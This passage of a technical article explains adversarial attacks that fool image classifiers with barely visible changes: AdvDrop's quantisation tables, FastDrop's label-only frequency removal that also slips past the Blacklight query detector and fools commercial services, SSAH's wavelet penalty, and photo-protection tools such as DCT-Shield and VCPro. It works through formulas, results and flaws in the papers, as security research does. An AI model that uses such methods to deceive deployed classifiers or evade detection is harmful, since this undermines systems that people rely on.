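minimise L(x′, y) over q, where x′ = D⁻¹(Q(D(x), q))

and no entry of q may differ from its starting value by more than a limit ε. For an untargeted attack, L is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label y. For a targeted attack, it is minus the logarithm of the target label's probability.

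Every step in q starts at 1, so rounding changes each coefficient by at most 0.5 and leaves the image practically unchanged. The attack then enlarges the steps, up to a limit that Duan and colleagues set at 20, 60 or 100 in their tests. At a limit of 100, even the coarsest patterns can have steps as large as those JPEG's example table uses for fine detail.

The formulas treat q as a single table, but Duan and colleagues say that the DCT gives them flexibility in where they drop information, which suggests that different blocks can have different steps. One table for the whole picture would give the attack only 64 numbers per channel to adjust, while separate tables for the 784 blocks of a 224 by 224 image would give it about 50,000.

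ε limits the table, not the perturbation. A coefficient can move by up to half a step, so a limit of 20 allows a typical pixel change of up to about 10 levels, and a limit of 100 allows about 50. Actual changes are usually much smaller because most fine-pattern coefficients in a photograph are close to zero, so rounding them to zero changes them only slightly.

### Why "dropping" can enlarge a coefficient

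Duan and colleagues write their attack as x − δ, where earlier attacks are written as x + δ. They explain that the minus sign only marks δ as information the image already had, and that the signs don't stand for literal subtraction and addition. Rounding can raise a coefficient as well as lower it. The table shows what happens to a coefficient of 37 as its step grows.

| Step | 37 ÷ step | Rounded | Coefficient afterwards |
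|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 20 | 1.85 | 2 | 40 |
| 24 | 1.54 | 2 | 48 |
| 25 | 1.48 | 1 | 25 |
| 60 | 0.62 | 1 | 60 |
| 73 | 0.51 | 1 | 73 |
| 75 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |

At a step of 73 the pattern is almost twice as strong as in the original, and at 75 it is gone. But the number of possible values always shrinks as the step grows. The coefficient of the flat pattern can take about 2,000 whole-number values at a step of 1, but only 103 at a step of 20 and 21 at a step of 100. "Dropping information" is accurate in this sense, although some details may become stronger.

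Unlike attacks that add noise, AdvDrop cannot add a pattern that a block lacks, because a coefficient of zero stays at zero whatever the step. It can only make a perfectly flat block uniformly lighter or darker, by up to about six levels at a step of 100. It therefore puts no speckle in the plain grey areas that are difficult for PerC-AL, but neighbouring blocks can end up with different brightnesses, and the edges between them may show.

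### Giving rounding a usable gradient

To improve the table, the attack has to compute how the loss would change if a step grew slightly. True rounding makes this hard because its graph is a staircase, with a derivative that is zero on the flat parts and doesn't exist at the jumps.

Multiplying by the step after rounding does leave some gradient, but it is misleading. At a step of 20, the coefficient 37 rounds to two steps, or 40. Extrapolating from the gradient there correctly gives 42 at a step of 21, but misses the fall from 48 to 25 between steps of 24 and 25. Once a coefficient has rounded to zero, its gradient is zero too.

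AdvDrop's solution comes from research on a different problem. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Soft Quantization*, wanted to train neural networks whose weights can take only a few values, and they replaced the staircase with a chain of smooth curves. Each curve is a hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function. Let t be the coefficient divided by its step, and n the whole number just below t. The smooth version of rounding is then

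n + ½ · (1 + s · tanh[k · (t − n − ½)])

with s = 1/(1 − α) and k = ln(2/α − 1). The number α, between 0 and 1, controls the shape. The factor s makes neighbouring curves meet. When α is close to 1, the curve is nearly a straight line and hardly alters the coefficient. As α approaches 0, it becomes the staircase.

For the coefficient of 37 and a step of 20, t is 1.85. The smooth version gives 37.3 at α = 0.5, 38.6 at α = 0.1 and 39.6 at α = 0.01, approaching the true result of 40. AdvDrop lowers α in equal amounts as it runs, so the gradients are informative early on, while the rounding is still approximate, and the rounding is almost exact by the end.

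One iteration of the attack has four steps:

1. Divide the DCT coefficients by the current table, apply the smooth rounding, multiply back and invert the DCT.
2. Run the classifier on the resulting image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry of the table.
3. Change each entry by exactly 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, staying within the limit ε. The size of the gradient plays no part, which keeps the entries whole numbers.
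4. Lower α.

The formulas printed in *AdvDrop* don't quite match this procedure. The update adds the sign of the gradient when it should subtract it. Adding it would raise the loss that the attack is supposed to minimise, and so make the right label more probable. The formula for ordinary rounding adds 0.5 before dividing by the step rather than after, which would turn 37 into 20 instead of 40 at a step of 20. In the smooth version, the scale s is printed as a logarithm that shrinks to zero along with α, so every coefficient would end up halfway between two multiples of its step. These are probably misprints, since an attack that followed the formulas literally could hardly have reached the reported success rates. The description above uses the form given by Gong and colleagues.

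Researchers have since studied how closely a smooth version can follow real JPEG compression. *Differentiable JPEG* (Reich et al., 2024) presents one that provides gradients for the image, the quality setting and the quantisation tables. Its output matched the ordinary JPEG program's more closely than the best earlier version's did, by 3.47 decibels of PSNR on average and by up to 9.51 at strong compression.

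### Success rates on ImageNet

Duan and colleagues ran white-box attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 2,000 ImageNet photographs that it had labelled correctly.

| Limit ε | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97.20% | 98.55% |
| 60 | 99.45% | 99.85% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 100% |

Targeted attacks were allowed 500 iterations and untargeted ones 50. A looser limit mainly saved time. To pass a 99% success rate in targeted attacks, AdvDrop needed 496 iterations on average with a limit of 20, but only 61 with a limit of 100.

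These iteration counts don't fit the printed method well. If every table entry starts at 1 and changes by 1 per iteration, no entry can exceed 51 after 50 iterations. Untargeted attacks with limits of 60 and 100 should then give identical results, but the reported rates differ slightly. The experiments may have used larger updates or a coarser starting table than the printed method describes.

AdvDrop also reduced the images' file size, by 36.32% on average at the limit of 100. PGD increased it, because the noise it adds is extra detail to store.

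To assess visual quality, Duan and colleagues ran AdvDrop and PGD at several settings each and plotted the images' LPIPS distance from the original against the change in file size. The AdvDrop images had lower LPIPS distances, even though their file sizes changed more. But PGD is a weak baseline for this comparison because it uses a fixed perturbation budget. Duan and colleagues included the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises the perturbation, in their tests of defences but not in this comparison. They did not ask people to judge the images.

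### Which parts of the method matter

Smooth rounding was essential to the attack. With ordinary rounding and everything else unchanged, the success rate was 5.00%. An earlier smooth version by Richard Shin and Dawn Song, which adds the cube of the rounding error to the rounded value, reached 65.20%. The tanh version reached 97.20%, the figure for targeted attacks at a limit of 20.

The gap between the two smooth versions may be partly due to a sign error. *AdvDrop* prints the earlier method's cubic term with its sign reversed, which would make the gradients point the wrong way. If the experiment used the formula as printed, the 65.20% understates the earlier method's performance.

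Another experiment removed ranges of frequencies from unattacked images. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 100% to 30.0% without the low frequencies, to 84.4% without the middle ones and to 86.5% without the high ones. The classifier therefore depends mostly on coarse patterns, as people do. AdvDrop still removed more high-frequency than low-frequency information. A likely reason is that a picture of fur or leaves has many fine-pattern coefficients of moderate size, which change a lot when their steps grow.

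Duan and colleagues compared where AdvDrop removed information with a map of the areas the classifier relied on. In a photograph of a cardoon, a thistle-like plant, the classifier relied mainly on the flower, and the attack removed detail from the flower and the green part beneath it. In a photograph of a penguin, the classifier relied on the head, but the attack mostly removed detail from the textured body. They concluded that the two areas overlap somewhat and that AdvDrop tends to remove detail from richly textured areas, but two photographs are too few to establish either point.

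The AdvDrop paper also argues for working with frequencies by testing images with fewer colours. With 4 bits per channel, or 16 levels, ResNet-50 was still right on 93.5% of images, and its accuracy collapsed only at 2 bits, to 11.1%. This does not settle whether the DCT helps, because the colour reduction was the same for every image, whereas AdvDrop's table was optimised against the classifier. A fair comparison would have optimised the colour levels as well.

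### The missing control

The experiments do not show how much of AdvDrop's success comes from choosing the right table rather than from coarse rounding in general. One could test this by shuffling the entries of each finished table, or replacing them all with their average, and applying the result to the same image. If the classifier still misclassified the image, the optimisation would have contributed little.

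Coarse rounding alone causes errors. When Duan and colleagues saved unaltered images as ordinary JPEG files at quality 10, accuracy fell below 60%. That is heavier compression than AdvDrop is allowed to use, since quality 10 normally multiplies the steps in the standard's example table by five, pushing most of them above 100. A uniform table within AdvDrop's limit would presumably cause fewer errors, but the published results don't show how many fewer.

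The targeted results are stronger evidence that the optimisation helps fool the classifier. Rounding that ignores the classifier would rarely produce one particular wrong label out of 999, so it can't explain a success rate of 97.20%. The untargeted rates are weaker evidence, especially at the limit of 100, where the rounding is coarsest.

### FastDrop: removing frequencies without gradients

*A Few Seconds Can Change Everything* (Mou, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced FastDrop, an attack that removes detail without an optimised table. It is designed for situations where the attacker sees only the label that a classifier returns. Other attacks in this setting usually need hundreds or thousands of queries per image, because they have to find a good direction by trial and error. Removing information takes fewer queries because an image contains a limited amount of it.

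FastDrop uses the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves that each span the whole picture. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Mou and colleagues alter only the amplitudes, because the phases carry most of the scene's structure. They divide the amplitudes of a 224 by 224 image into 112 square rings, each one value wide, and sort the rings by average amplitude.

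The attack sets the weakest rings, which usually hold the finest detail, to zero and checks the classifier's label. It continues with stronger rings until the label changes. It then goes back through the deleted rings in reverse order and restores each one unless doing so would bring back the right label. A second restoration pass recovers a few more. On ResNet-50, perturbations were 38% smaller on average after two passes than after one.

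On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, FastDrop fooled ResNet-50 every time, with an average of 13.7 queries and a median L2 norm of 15.0. HopSkipJump, a leading conventional attack, needed 1,245 queries for a norm of 15.1. Starting with the strongest rings raised FastDrop's figures to 63.4 queries and a norm of 164.6. FastDrop also fooled commercial image-recognition services from Baidu and Tencent on at least 99.9% of ImageNet photographs, with averages of 5.1 and 18.5 queries. Using so few queries helps it evade Blacklight, a defence that looks for many similar queries in a row. Blacklight detected 4% of FastDrop's attacks on ResNet-50 and all of HopSkipJump's.

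However, FastDrop's perturbations are large. On the 0-to-1 scale, a norm of 15 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image changes every value by about 10 levels out of 255. DDN, which has access to gradients, needed only about a fortieth of that norm in untargeted attacks on ImageNet. FastDrop also cannot make the classifier output a chosen label.

AdvDrop lacks a control that removes detail without using gradients. In the results above, deleting rings in a fixed order changed ResNet-50's label on 98.4% of images, even without the restoring passes. An untargeted attack can therefore reach a success rate near 100% without gradients if it may remove enough detail. To show that its gradients help, AdvDrop would have to reach the same rate while removing less detail, but Duan and colleagues report no pixel norms that would allow the comparison.

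### DCT-Shield: changing the coefficients to protect a photograph

The same transform can also protect pictures from unwanted editing. Many AI image editors are diffusion models, which generate or alter pictures by removing noise in stages. Before editing a photograph, they pass it through an encoder, a network that condenses it into a much smaller set of numbers. If a perturbation disrupts the encoder's output, the edit goes wrong. Earlier tools added such perturbations to the pixel values, but these were often visible, and JPEG compression could remove them.

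DCT-Shield, by Bala and colleagues, changes the JPEG coefficients rather than the table that AdvDrop changes. It first converts the photograph to rounded JPEG coefficients, then adds a perturbation to these whole numbers, by default no larger than 1. Because the addition comes after the rounding, the gradient doesn't have to pass through the rounding function, and the method needs no smooth substitute for it. DCT-Shield runs PGD for 1,000 iterations to bring the encoder's output as close to zero as possible.

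A change of 1 in a rounded coefficient is a full step, so it can survive when the picture is saved as a JPEG again. Bala and colleagues found that images made for a given quality setting kept most of their protection at higher settings. The attack no longer only drops information, because it can change a coefficient from 0 to 1, which adds a pattern that the block did not have.

DCT-Shield was compared with four pixel-based tools on 150 photographs, using the editor InstructPix2Pix. The pixel-based tools could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels. PhotoGuard came closest to DCT-Shield in visual quality.

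| Measure | PhotoGuard | DCT-Shield |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is closer to the original) | 28.3 | 27.6 |
| SSIM (higher is closer) | 0.829 | 0.822 |
| LPIPS (lower is closer) | 0.284 | 0.267 |
| FID (lower is closer) | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| People's score for visual quality | 3.96 | 4.22 |
| People's score for protection | 4.16 | 4.35 |

PhotoGuard changed the pixels slightly less than DCT-Shield did, as measured by PSNR, but people preferred the look of the DCT-Shield images. This is modest evidence that changes arranged by frequency can be less conspicuous than pixel noise of about the same size. They may still be visible, since a PSNR of 27.6 corresponds to a typical change of about 11 levels.

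Some tasks needed a special version of the method. Bala and colleagues perturbed only the brightness channel, and concentrated the changes on the regions at risk, to stop an editor from cutting a person out of a photograph and painting in a new background. People rated this protection at 4.12 on a set of 56 images, against 3.96 for DiffusionGuard, a tool built for this task. The brightness-only version also withstood strong JPEG compression better, which makes sense because JPEG discards more detail from colour than from brightness.

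Adjusting JPEG's rounding can also help a classifier. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) trains the network together with JPEG-style compression and designs the quantisation tables to improve recognition. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels, the resulting classifiers were up to 15% more robust against the gradient-sign attack and up to 6% more robust against PGD than ordinary ones.

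## How does SSAH confine its changes to fine detail?

SSAH, short for "semantic similarity attack on high-frequency components", is designed to leave the coarser content of a picture alone. It can add new detail, whereas AdvDrop coarsens detail that the picture already has. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) built SSAH from two parts in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*. The first is a loss that fools the classifier by changing the image's features, the numbers a network computes just before it scores the labels. The second is a penalty on changes to the coarse part of the image's wavelet transform. *DASH* (2025), a later paper on attacks, mentions only the penalty in its summary of SSAH, but the feature loss is a large part of why SSAH changes images so little.

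### An attack on features

In a classifier such as ResNet-50, an encoder f turns the image into a list of features (2,048 numbers in ResNet-50). A final layer computes each label's score by multiplying these features by a separate set of weights for that label. PerC-AL and AdvDrop are both designed to change those scores. Luo and colleagues object that this ties an attack to the classifier's list of labels, because a photograph of something outside the list has no correct label to move away from. SSAH therefore does not use the final layer and works on the features instead.

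It compares two images a and b by the cosine similarity of their features:

sim(a, b) = f(a) · f(b) / (‖f(a)‖ × ‖f(b)‖)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features, treated as arrows. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ResNet features are never negative, so their similarity always lies between 0 and 1.

SSAH processes a batch of images together. For each altered image, let s be its similarity to its own original, and t its similarity to whichever other original in the batch it resembles least. In its simplest form, the attack minimises

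max(0, s − t)

This pushes the image's features away from those of the original and pulls them towards those of a very different picture. The loss reaches zero when the altered image is no more similar to its original than to the least similar picture in the batch. The attack recomputes the similarities at every iteration, so the picture that supplies t can change. The calculation uses no labels, but the attack is still white-box because it needs the encoder's gradients. The batch must contain at least two images.

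For a targeted attack, t is the similarity to one chosen picture from the target category. The attacker must know what that picture shows, but the loss is otherwise the same. Luo and colleagues traced an altered image of a horse on a two-dimensional map of CIFAR-10 features, where it moved from the horse images to the ship images within 40 iterations.

This loss doesn't include the classifier's label, and the published SSAH algorithm, unlike DDN and PerC-AL, doesn't check the label between iterations. It runs for a fixed number of iterations (150 on CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNet) and returns the last image. It relies on the label changing once the features have moved far enough. This usually happens, with an untargeted success rate of 98.01% on ImageNet.

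### Weights that stop the attack early

The simple loss pushes equally hard on both similarities, whatever their values. Luo and colleagues replaced it with a weighted version adapted from Circle loss, a method of training networks for tasks such as face recognition, where photographs of the same person should have similar features and photographs of different people should not. *Circle Loss* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which both similarities are 0.8, which is nearly high enough for two photographs of one person but much too high for photographs of two different people. Ordinary losses correct both with the same force, while Circle loss gives each similarity a weight that grows with its distance from the ideal value.

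In SSAH, the weighted loss is

L = max(0, α · s − β · t)

with α = max(0, s − m) and β = max(0, 1 + m − t)

The margin m is 0.2 by default. The weights α and β control how strongly the gradient acts on each similarity. The altered image starts out identical to its original, so s is 1. If t is 0.2, then α is 0.8, β is 1.0 and the loss is 0.6. Once s has fallen to 0.7 and t has risen to 0.3, α is 0.5, β is 0.9 and the loss is 0.08. The push away from the original has then weakened by more than a third, but the pull towards the other picture has weakened by only a tenth.

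Luo and colleagues call the weights "self-paced" and present them as a way to avoid unnecessary changes. In the formula, the gradient vanishes once the loss reaches zero, so the features stop moving. The table gives the similarity to the original at which this happens if t is 0.3.

| Version of the loss | Similarity to the original when the loss reaches zero |
|---|---|
| No weights | 0.30 |
| Weights, m = 0 | 0.46 |
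| Weights, m = 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Weights, m = 0.4 | 0.81 |

The weights therefore stop the attack while the features are still fairly close to those of the original image, and a larger margin stops it sooner. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, by contrast, a larger confidence margin κ requires a stronger perturbation.

### The Haar wavelet transform

The feature loss doesn't control what the perturbation looks like, so SSAH also uses a discrete wavelet transform (DWT), which separates an image into coarse and fine components. It uses the oldest and simplest kind, the Haar transform, which Alfréd Haar proposed in 1909 and which needs only sums and differences of neighbouring values.

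Take a block of 2 by 2 pixels with values a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. One step of the Haar transform replaces these four values with four others:

- coarse value: (a + b + c + d) / 2
- left minus right: (a − b + c − d) / 2
- top minus bottom: (a + b − c − d) / 2
- diagonal difference: (a − b − c + d) / 2

The coarse values from all the blocks form a half-size copy of the image, and the other three sets contain the fine detail. For a colour image, the transform is applied to each channel separately, as *WaveCNet* (2021) describes. Luo and colleagues credit *Wavelet Integrated CNNs for Noise-Robust Image Classification* (2020) with implementing the transform as a network layer, which makes it easy to use in an attack that needs gradients.

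Suppose the top row of a block is 120 and 130 and the bottom row is 140 and 150. The coarse value is 270, and the three differences are −10, −20 and 0. The inverse transform recovers the pixels exactly. For example, the top-left pixel is (270 − 10 − 20 + 0) / 2 = 120.

SSAH reconstructs the image from the coarse component alone, with all the differences set to zero. Every pixel in the example then becomes 270 / 2 = 135, the mean of the four original values. The same holds for any block, because half the coarse value is always (a + b + c + d) / 4. The reconstruction, written φ(x), is therefore the image with each pixel replaced by the mean of its 2 by 2 block, and it looks like a slightly pixelated photograph.

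The penalty adds up the absolute differences between the reconstructions of the original and the altered image:

D = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁

SSAH minimises λ · D + L, where L is the weighted feature loss and the penalty weight λ is 0.1 by default.

### What costs nothing

The mean of an altered block is the mean of the original block plus the mean of the four changes. When the penalty subtracts one reconstruction from the other, the original cancels out:

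φ(x′) − φ(x) = φ(δ)

The penalty therefore depends only on the perturbation δ. Each block contributes four times the size of its mean change, which is the absolute value of the sum of its four pixel changes. In levels out of 255, that gives the following costs for one channel:

| Changes, top row / bottom row | Sum | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| +5, +5 / +5, +5 | 20 | 20 |
| +5, 0 / 0, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| +5, −5 / −5, +5 | 0 | 0 |
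| +50, −50 / −50, +50 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty limits how coarse the changes can be, but not how much they can alter each pixel's value. A checkerboard of plus and minus 5 levels adds nothing to the penalty, so the attack could spread it across a clear sky. The same is true of a checkerboard of plus and minus 50 levels, which would be obvious on most screens.

Other parts of the method keep the fine changes small. The feature loss has no effect once it reaches zero, and the optimiser starts from the original image and takes small steps. SSAH adjusts a variable r = arctanh(2x′ − 1) rather than the pixel value x′ itself, which keeps x′ between 0 and 1. At Luo and colleagues' learning rate, one step moves a mid-grey pixel by about an eighth of a level, and a nearly black or nearly white one by much less. Over 200 iterations, a mid-grey pixel could move by roughly 25 levels at most. In practice,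 the largest change in an ImageNet photograph averaged about 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, or two to three levels.

The typical change was about one level, so saving the image in whole levels could remove or distort much of the perturbation. SSAH's published algorithm, unlike PerC-AL's, has no rounding step.

### Why the penalty cannot find edges

Luo and colleagues say they wanted to move perturbations to parts of a picture where people notice them less, such as edges and complex textures. They illustrate this with a photograph in which changes are harder to see among dense bubbles than on the smooth background. But the original image cancels out of the penalty, so a given perturbation receives the same penalty anywhere in the picture. If SSAH does favour edges and textures, the feature loss must be the reason.

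The perturbations that Luo and colleagues display suggest that SSAH favours edges and textures, though the evidence is only a few selected pictures. In these, the feature loss alone changes the main object and parts of the smooth background, while the full attack gradually concentrates on edges and textures. The encoder may react more strongly to fine changes near existing edges, in which case the gradient of the feature loss would be largest there once the penalty has ruled out broad changes. This effect would depend on the particular network and would not protect every smooth area.

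Unlike PerC-AL's texture variant, SSAH does not directly steer its changes towards texture. It can also put a checkerboard in a flat block, which AdvDrop cannot do. SSAH ignores differences between colours, so it penalises a change in a block's mean as much in the blue channel as in the green, even where the blue change is much less visible by CIEDE2000.

Whether the penalty treats a change as coarse also depends on where the blocks fall. Suppose a change consists of vertical stripes two pixels wide that alternate between plus and minus 5 levels. If the stripes line up with the blocks, every block is wholly lighter or wholly darker and adds 20 to the penalty. Moving the pattern one pixel to the right would look the same to a viewer, but every block would then contain one lighter and one darker column, and the penalty would be zero.

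Replacing each block with its mean might undo the attack. If the penalty works, φ(x′) is almost identical to φ(x), so the averaging removes nearly all of the perturbation. It also blurs the picture, so the classifier would have to work well on slightly blurred images. *Wavelet Integrated CNNs for Noise-Robust Image Classification* applies a related idea inside the network, using wavelets to preserve object structure while suppressing noise, and reports higher accuracy and better resistance to noise.

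### What each part contributes

Luo and colleagues used a score called LF, the average L2 norm of φ(x) − φ(x′), to measure how much the coarse component changes. They tested SSAH with and without its main parts in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, using ImageNet photographs.

| Version | L2 as printed | FID | LF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature loss without self-paced weights | 3.12 | 5.83 | 1.40 |
| Feature loss with self-paced weights | 2.34 | 4.63 | 1.05 |
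| The same with the wavelet penalty (SSAH) | 1.81 | 3.90 | 0.06 |

The self-paced weights reduced both L2 and LF by a quarter, so the perturbation became smaller but kept the same balance between coarse and fine changes. This is what one would expect if the weights mainly stop the attack earlier. In a separate test on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, pixel changes were also smaller with the weights.

The wavelet penalty had a different effect. It lowered LF by 94% and L2 by 23%. As with PerC-AL and C2, the fall in LF shows only that the optimisation works, because the penalty minimises nearly the same quantity. (The penalty uses absolute differences where LF uses squares, but both are zero for exactly the same perturbations.)

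FID is a more independent measure, and it fell by 1.20 with the weights, which have nothing to do with frequency, and by 0.73 with the penalty. Even the version with neither part had a lower FID than any rival attack in the same tests, so SSAH's low FID does not come mainly from its wavelets. The penalty may still matter for visibility in ways that FID misses.

The L2 figures are probably squared norms. For MIM, an iterated gradient-sign attack limited to 8 levels per value, the paper gives an L2 of 91.78 on ImageNet. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by the full 8 levels gives a norm of only 12.2. The LF figures seem to be squared too, since MIM's is 39.42, also above 12.2.

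If L2 and LF are both squares, subtracting LF from L2 gives the part of the perturbation that lies in fine detail, because the Haar transform preserves the sum of squares. With the penalty, that part rose from 1.29 to 1.75, while the coarse part's share of the total fell from 45% to 3%. For random noise, that share would be 25%, because one of every four wavelet values is coarse. On this reading, the attack partly made up for the lost coarse changes with additional fine ones.

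Adding the penalty lowered FID on all three datasets, in both untargeted and targeted attacks. The largest fall was in targeted attacks on ImageNet, from 8.64 to 6.42, and the smallest was in untargeted attacks on CIFAR-100, from 9.68 to 9.20. The attacks remained almost as effective, with untargeted success on ImageNet falling from 98.56% to 98.01%.

### Sensitivity to the settings

Luo and colleagues varied the margin m and the penalty weight λ on CIFAR-10. Results were fairly stable for m between 0 and 0.2 and λ between 0.1 and 1. But with m at 0.4, the success rate was only 82.02% without the penalty and fell to 60.98% as λ rose to 1.

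The first of these drops is consistent with the stopping points calculated above. At m = 0.4, the feature loss can reach zero while the altered image's features are still very close to the original's, so many images keep the right label. Luo and colleagues similarly explain the further drop by saying that a large margin weakens the attack, so a heavy penalty easily outweighs it.

These numbers may not apply to larger images. The penalty is a sum over pixels, and an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The same λ therefore gives the penalty much more weight relative to the feature loss, which stays on the same scale. For ImageNet, the paper shows how different settings change the perturbation of a single photograph, but gives no success rates.

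Batch size made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. As it grew from 32 images to 10,000, the success rate stayed between 99.89% and 99.95% and LF between 0.02 and 0.03. This is reassuring, because the attack takes its direction from the other images in the batch. But CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, so a random batch of 32 almost certainly includes pictures of several very different things. A much smaller batch, or one of similar pictures, would be a harder test.

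### VCPro: the same penalty for protecting photographs

The low-frequency penalty also works without SSAH's feature loss. *Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2024; later published at the AI conference AAAI) uses it in VCPro, a tool that alters personal photographs so that image generators cannot easily learn from them. Methods such as Textual Inversion and DreamBooth let anyone adapt a generator to a particular person from a few photographs and then produce fake pictures of that person. Earlier tools can disrupt this process, but they tend to cover the whole photograph with visible texture.

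VCPro lets the owner mark the part that needs protection, such as a face. An image generator of this kind learns by predicting the noise in a picture to which random noise has been added. VCPro looks for a perturbation that makes these predictions worse inside the marked area and better outside it. If R is the prediction error inside the area minus the error outside, VCPro minimises

c · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² − R

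Here φ reconstructs the image from block means, as in SSAH, but the penalty squares the differences. VCPro also limits each pixel change to 8 levels, which bounds the strength of a fine checkerboard pattern.

Mi and colleagues tested what the wavelets contribute by replacing the penalty with an ordinary squared difference between pixels and measuring the changes in a set of face photographs.

| Measure | Pixel penalty | Wavelet penalty |
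|---|---|---|
| Average coarse change | 17.39 | 6.80 |
| Average fine change | 11.47 | 6.98 |
| Coarse share of the total | 60.26% | 49.37% |

The coarse share fell, as intended, but about half of the measured change was still coarse. The fine changes also shrank, which is surprising because the wavelet penalty doesn't limit them. The pixel penalty counts both coarse and fine changes, so for any given perturbation it is at least as large as the wavelet penalty. At the same weight c, one would expect it to produce less fine change than the wavelet penalty. The two versions may therefore have differed in something else, such as how heavily the penalty counted in practice. The measure of fine change also misses changes that rearrange detail without making it stronger or weaker, because it compares only the strength of the detail in each block before and after.

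A heavier penalty made the photographs look better but protected them less. As the penalty's weight, c, rose from 0 to 1, FID fell from 68.18 to 15.33 (lower is better). Mi and colleagues measured protection by adding up automatic quality scores for the pictures that Textual Inversion and DreamBooth produced, so a lower total means better protection. Unprotected photographs had a total of 7.56. For protected ones, the total rose from 3.15 at c = 0 to a peak of 5.43 at c = 0.5, then fell to 4.75 at c = 1. The team chose c = 0.1, which gave an FID of 27.04 and a total of 4.37.

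Mi and colleagues also asked 50 people to compare images side by side. VCPro's photographs won 68% to 96% of the votes against those from five other protection tools. But against the unaltered originals, they lost 64% of the votes on one set of faces and 77% on the other, so people could often tell that something had changed. The comparison with other tools doesn't isolate the effect of the wavelet penalty, because VCPro also differs from them in its marked area and its search for a small perturbation.

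Blurring the photographs weakened the protection, as expected for changes that lie partly in fine detail. Textual Inversion scored 0.24 on an automatic measure of generated face quality with unprotected photographs and 0.03 with protected ones. With protected photographs, the score rose to 0.18 after blurring and to 0.12 after JPEG compression at quality 75. Scores varied widely between images, but on average the blur undid about 70% of the protection by this measure.

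## What happens when the constraint is a structural or learned similarity score?

CIEDE2000, the DCT and the wavelet penalty each capture one aspect of vision, such as the colour of a pixel or the coarseness of a pattern. A more general approach is to build the attack around a score that researchers already use to compare whole images, such as SSIM or LPIPS, but the attack can then make visible changes that the score doesn't measure well.

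### SSIM as a limit

For two image regions x and y, SSIM is the product of two factors:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μ_x μ_y + C₁) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)] · [(2cov + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

The first factor compares the mean brightnesses μ_x and μ_y. The second compares contrast and pattern, using the variances σ_x² and σ_y² and the covariance of the two regions. The constants C₁ and C₂, about 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255, keep the fractions stable when a region is dark or flat.

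Unlike CIEDE2000 and the SSAH penalty, SSIM takes account of texture. Random noise that has a standard deviation of three levels and leaves a region's mean unchanged lowers SSIM to 0.87 in a perfectly flat region, but only to 0.99 in a textured region with a standard deviation of 20 levels. SSIM also changes very little with brightness, and raising a whole mid-grey region by five levels lowers it by less than 0.001. The SSAH penalty, by contrast, is heavy for an even shift and zero for a fine checkerboard.

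*Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) introduces an attack that tries to fool the classifier while keeping SSIM above a threshold. SSIM is a product of two factors, which is awkward to optimise, so the attack sets a separate lower limit for each factor. The weight on each limit adjusts during the run, much as in the augmented Lagrangian attack. An outer search tunes the balance between these limits and misclassification, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack. One version starts from the original image and the other from the result of the elastic net attack, which minimises a mixture of the sum of the absolute changes and the sum of their squares.

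It is unclear whether the attack benefits from SSIM's sensitivity to texture. SSIM programs usually compare small windows and average the results, but the attack's printed formulas use the mean and variance of the whole image. If the attack follows those formulas, its second limit is close to an L2 limit scaled to the image's contrast. But the reported scores must come from the windowed version. One altered handwritten 3, with an L2 norm of 2.69, scores 0.39, while the whole-image formula would give a typical digit more than 0.9.

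Against an adversarially trained classifier for handwritten digits, PGD succeeded on 7% of images, while the elastic net attack and both SSIM attacks succeeded on all or nearly all. The elastic net attack made some digits unreadable, including a 3. Starting the SSIM attack from that altered 3 raised its SSIM score from 0.39 to 0.58 and made it readable, but barely changed the L2 norm.

Hameed and György also attacked three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, using 1,000 images. With no minimum SSIM, both SSIM attacks succeeded every time. When an SSIM of at least 0.9 was required, the SSIM attack's success rate against the classifier that had best resisted PGD was 20 percentage points higher than the elastic net attack's. These images are still recognisable, but they look altered. Hameed and György acknowledge that changes can be visible even when SSIM is at least 0.95.

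### How LPIPS measures distance

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced LPIPS, which compares features from several layers of a network such as AlexNet. At each position in a layer, it scales the list of features to length 1, so that only their proportions matter. The distance is then

d(x, x′) = Σ_l 1/(H_l W_l) · Σ_h,w ‖w_l ⊙ (F_l(x) − F_l(x′))‖²

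F_l is the set of scaled features of layer l, which has H_l by W_l positions, and w_l is a list of weights, one per feature. LPIPS averages the squared differences over positions and adds up the results across layers.

Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements, most of them about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Across six test sets, the L2 norm agreed with people's choices 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%. AlexNet features reached 68.9% without any weights being fitted to the judgements. Human consistency set a ceiling of 73.9%, so AlexNet closed about half of the gap between the L2 norm and that ceiling. The distortions included noise, blur, compression and the output of image-processing programs, but no perturbations designed to fool a network.

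### Attacks within an LPIPS limit

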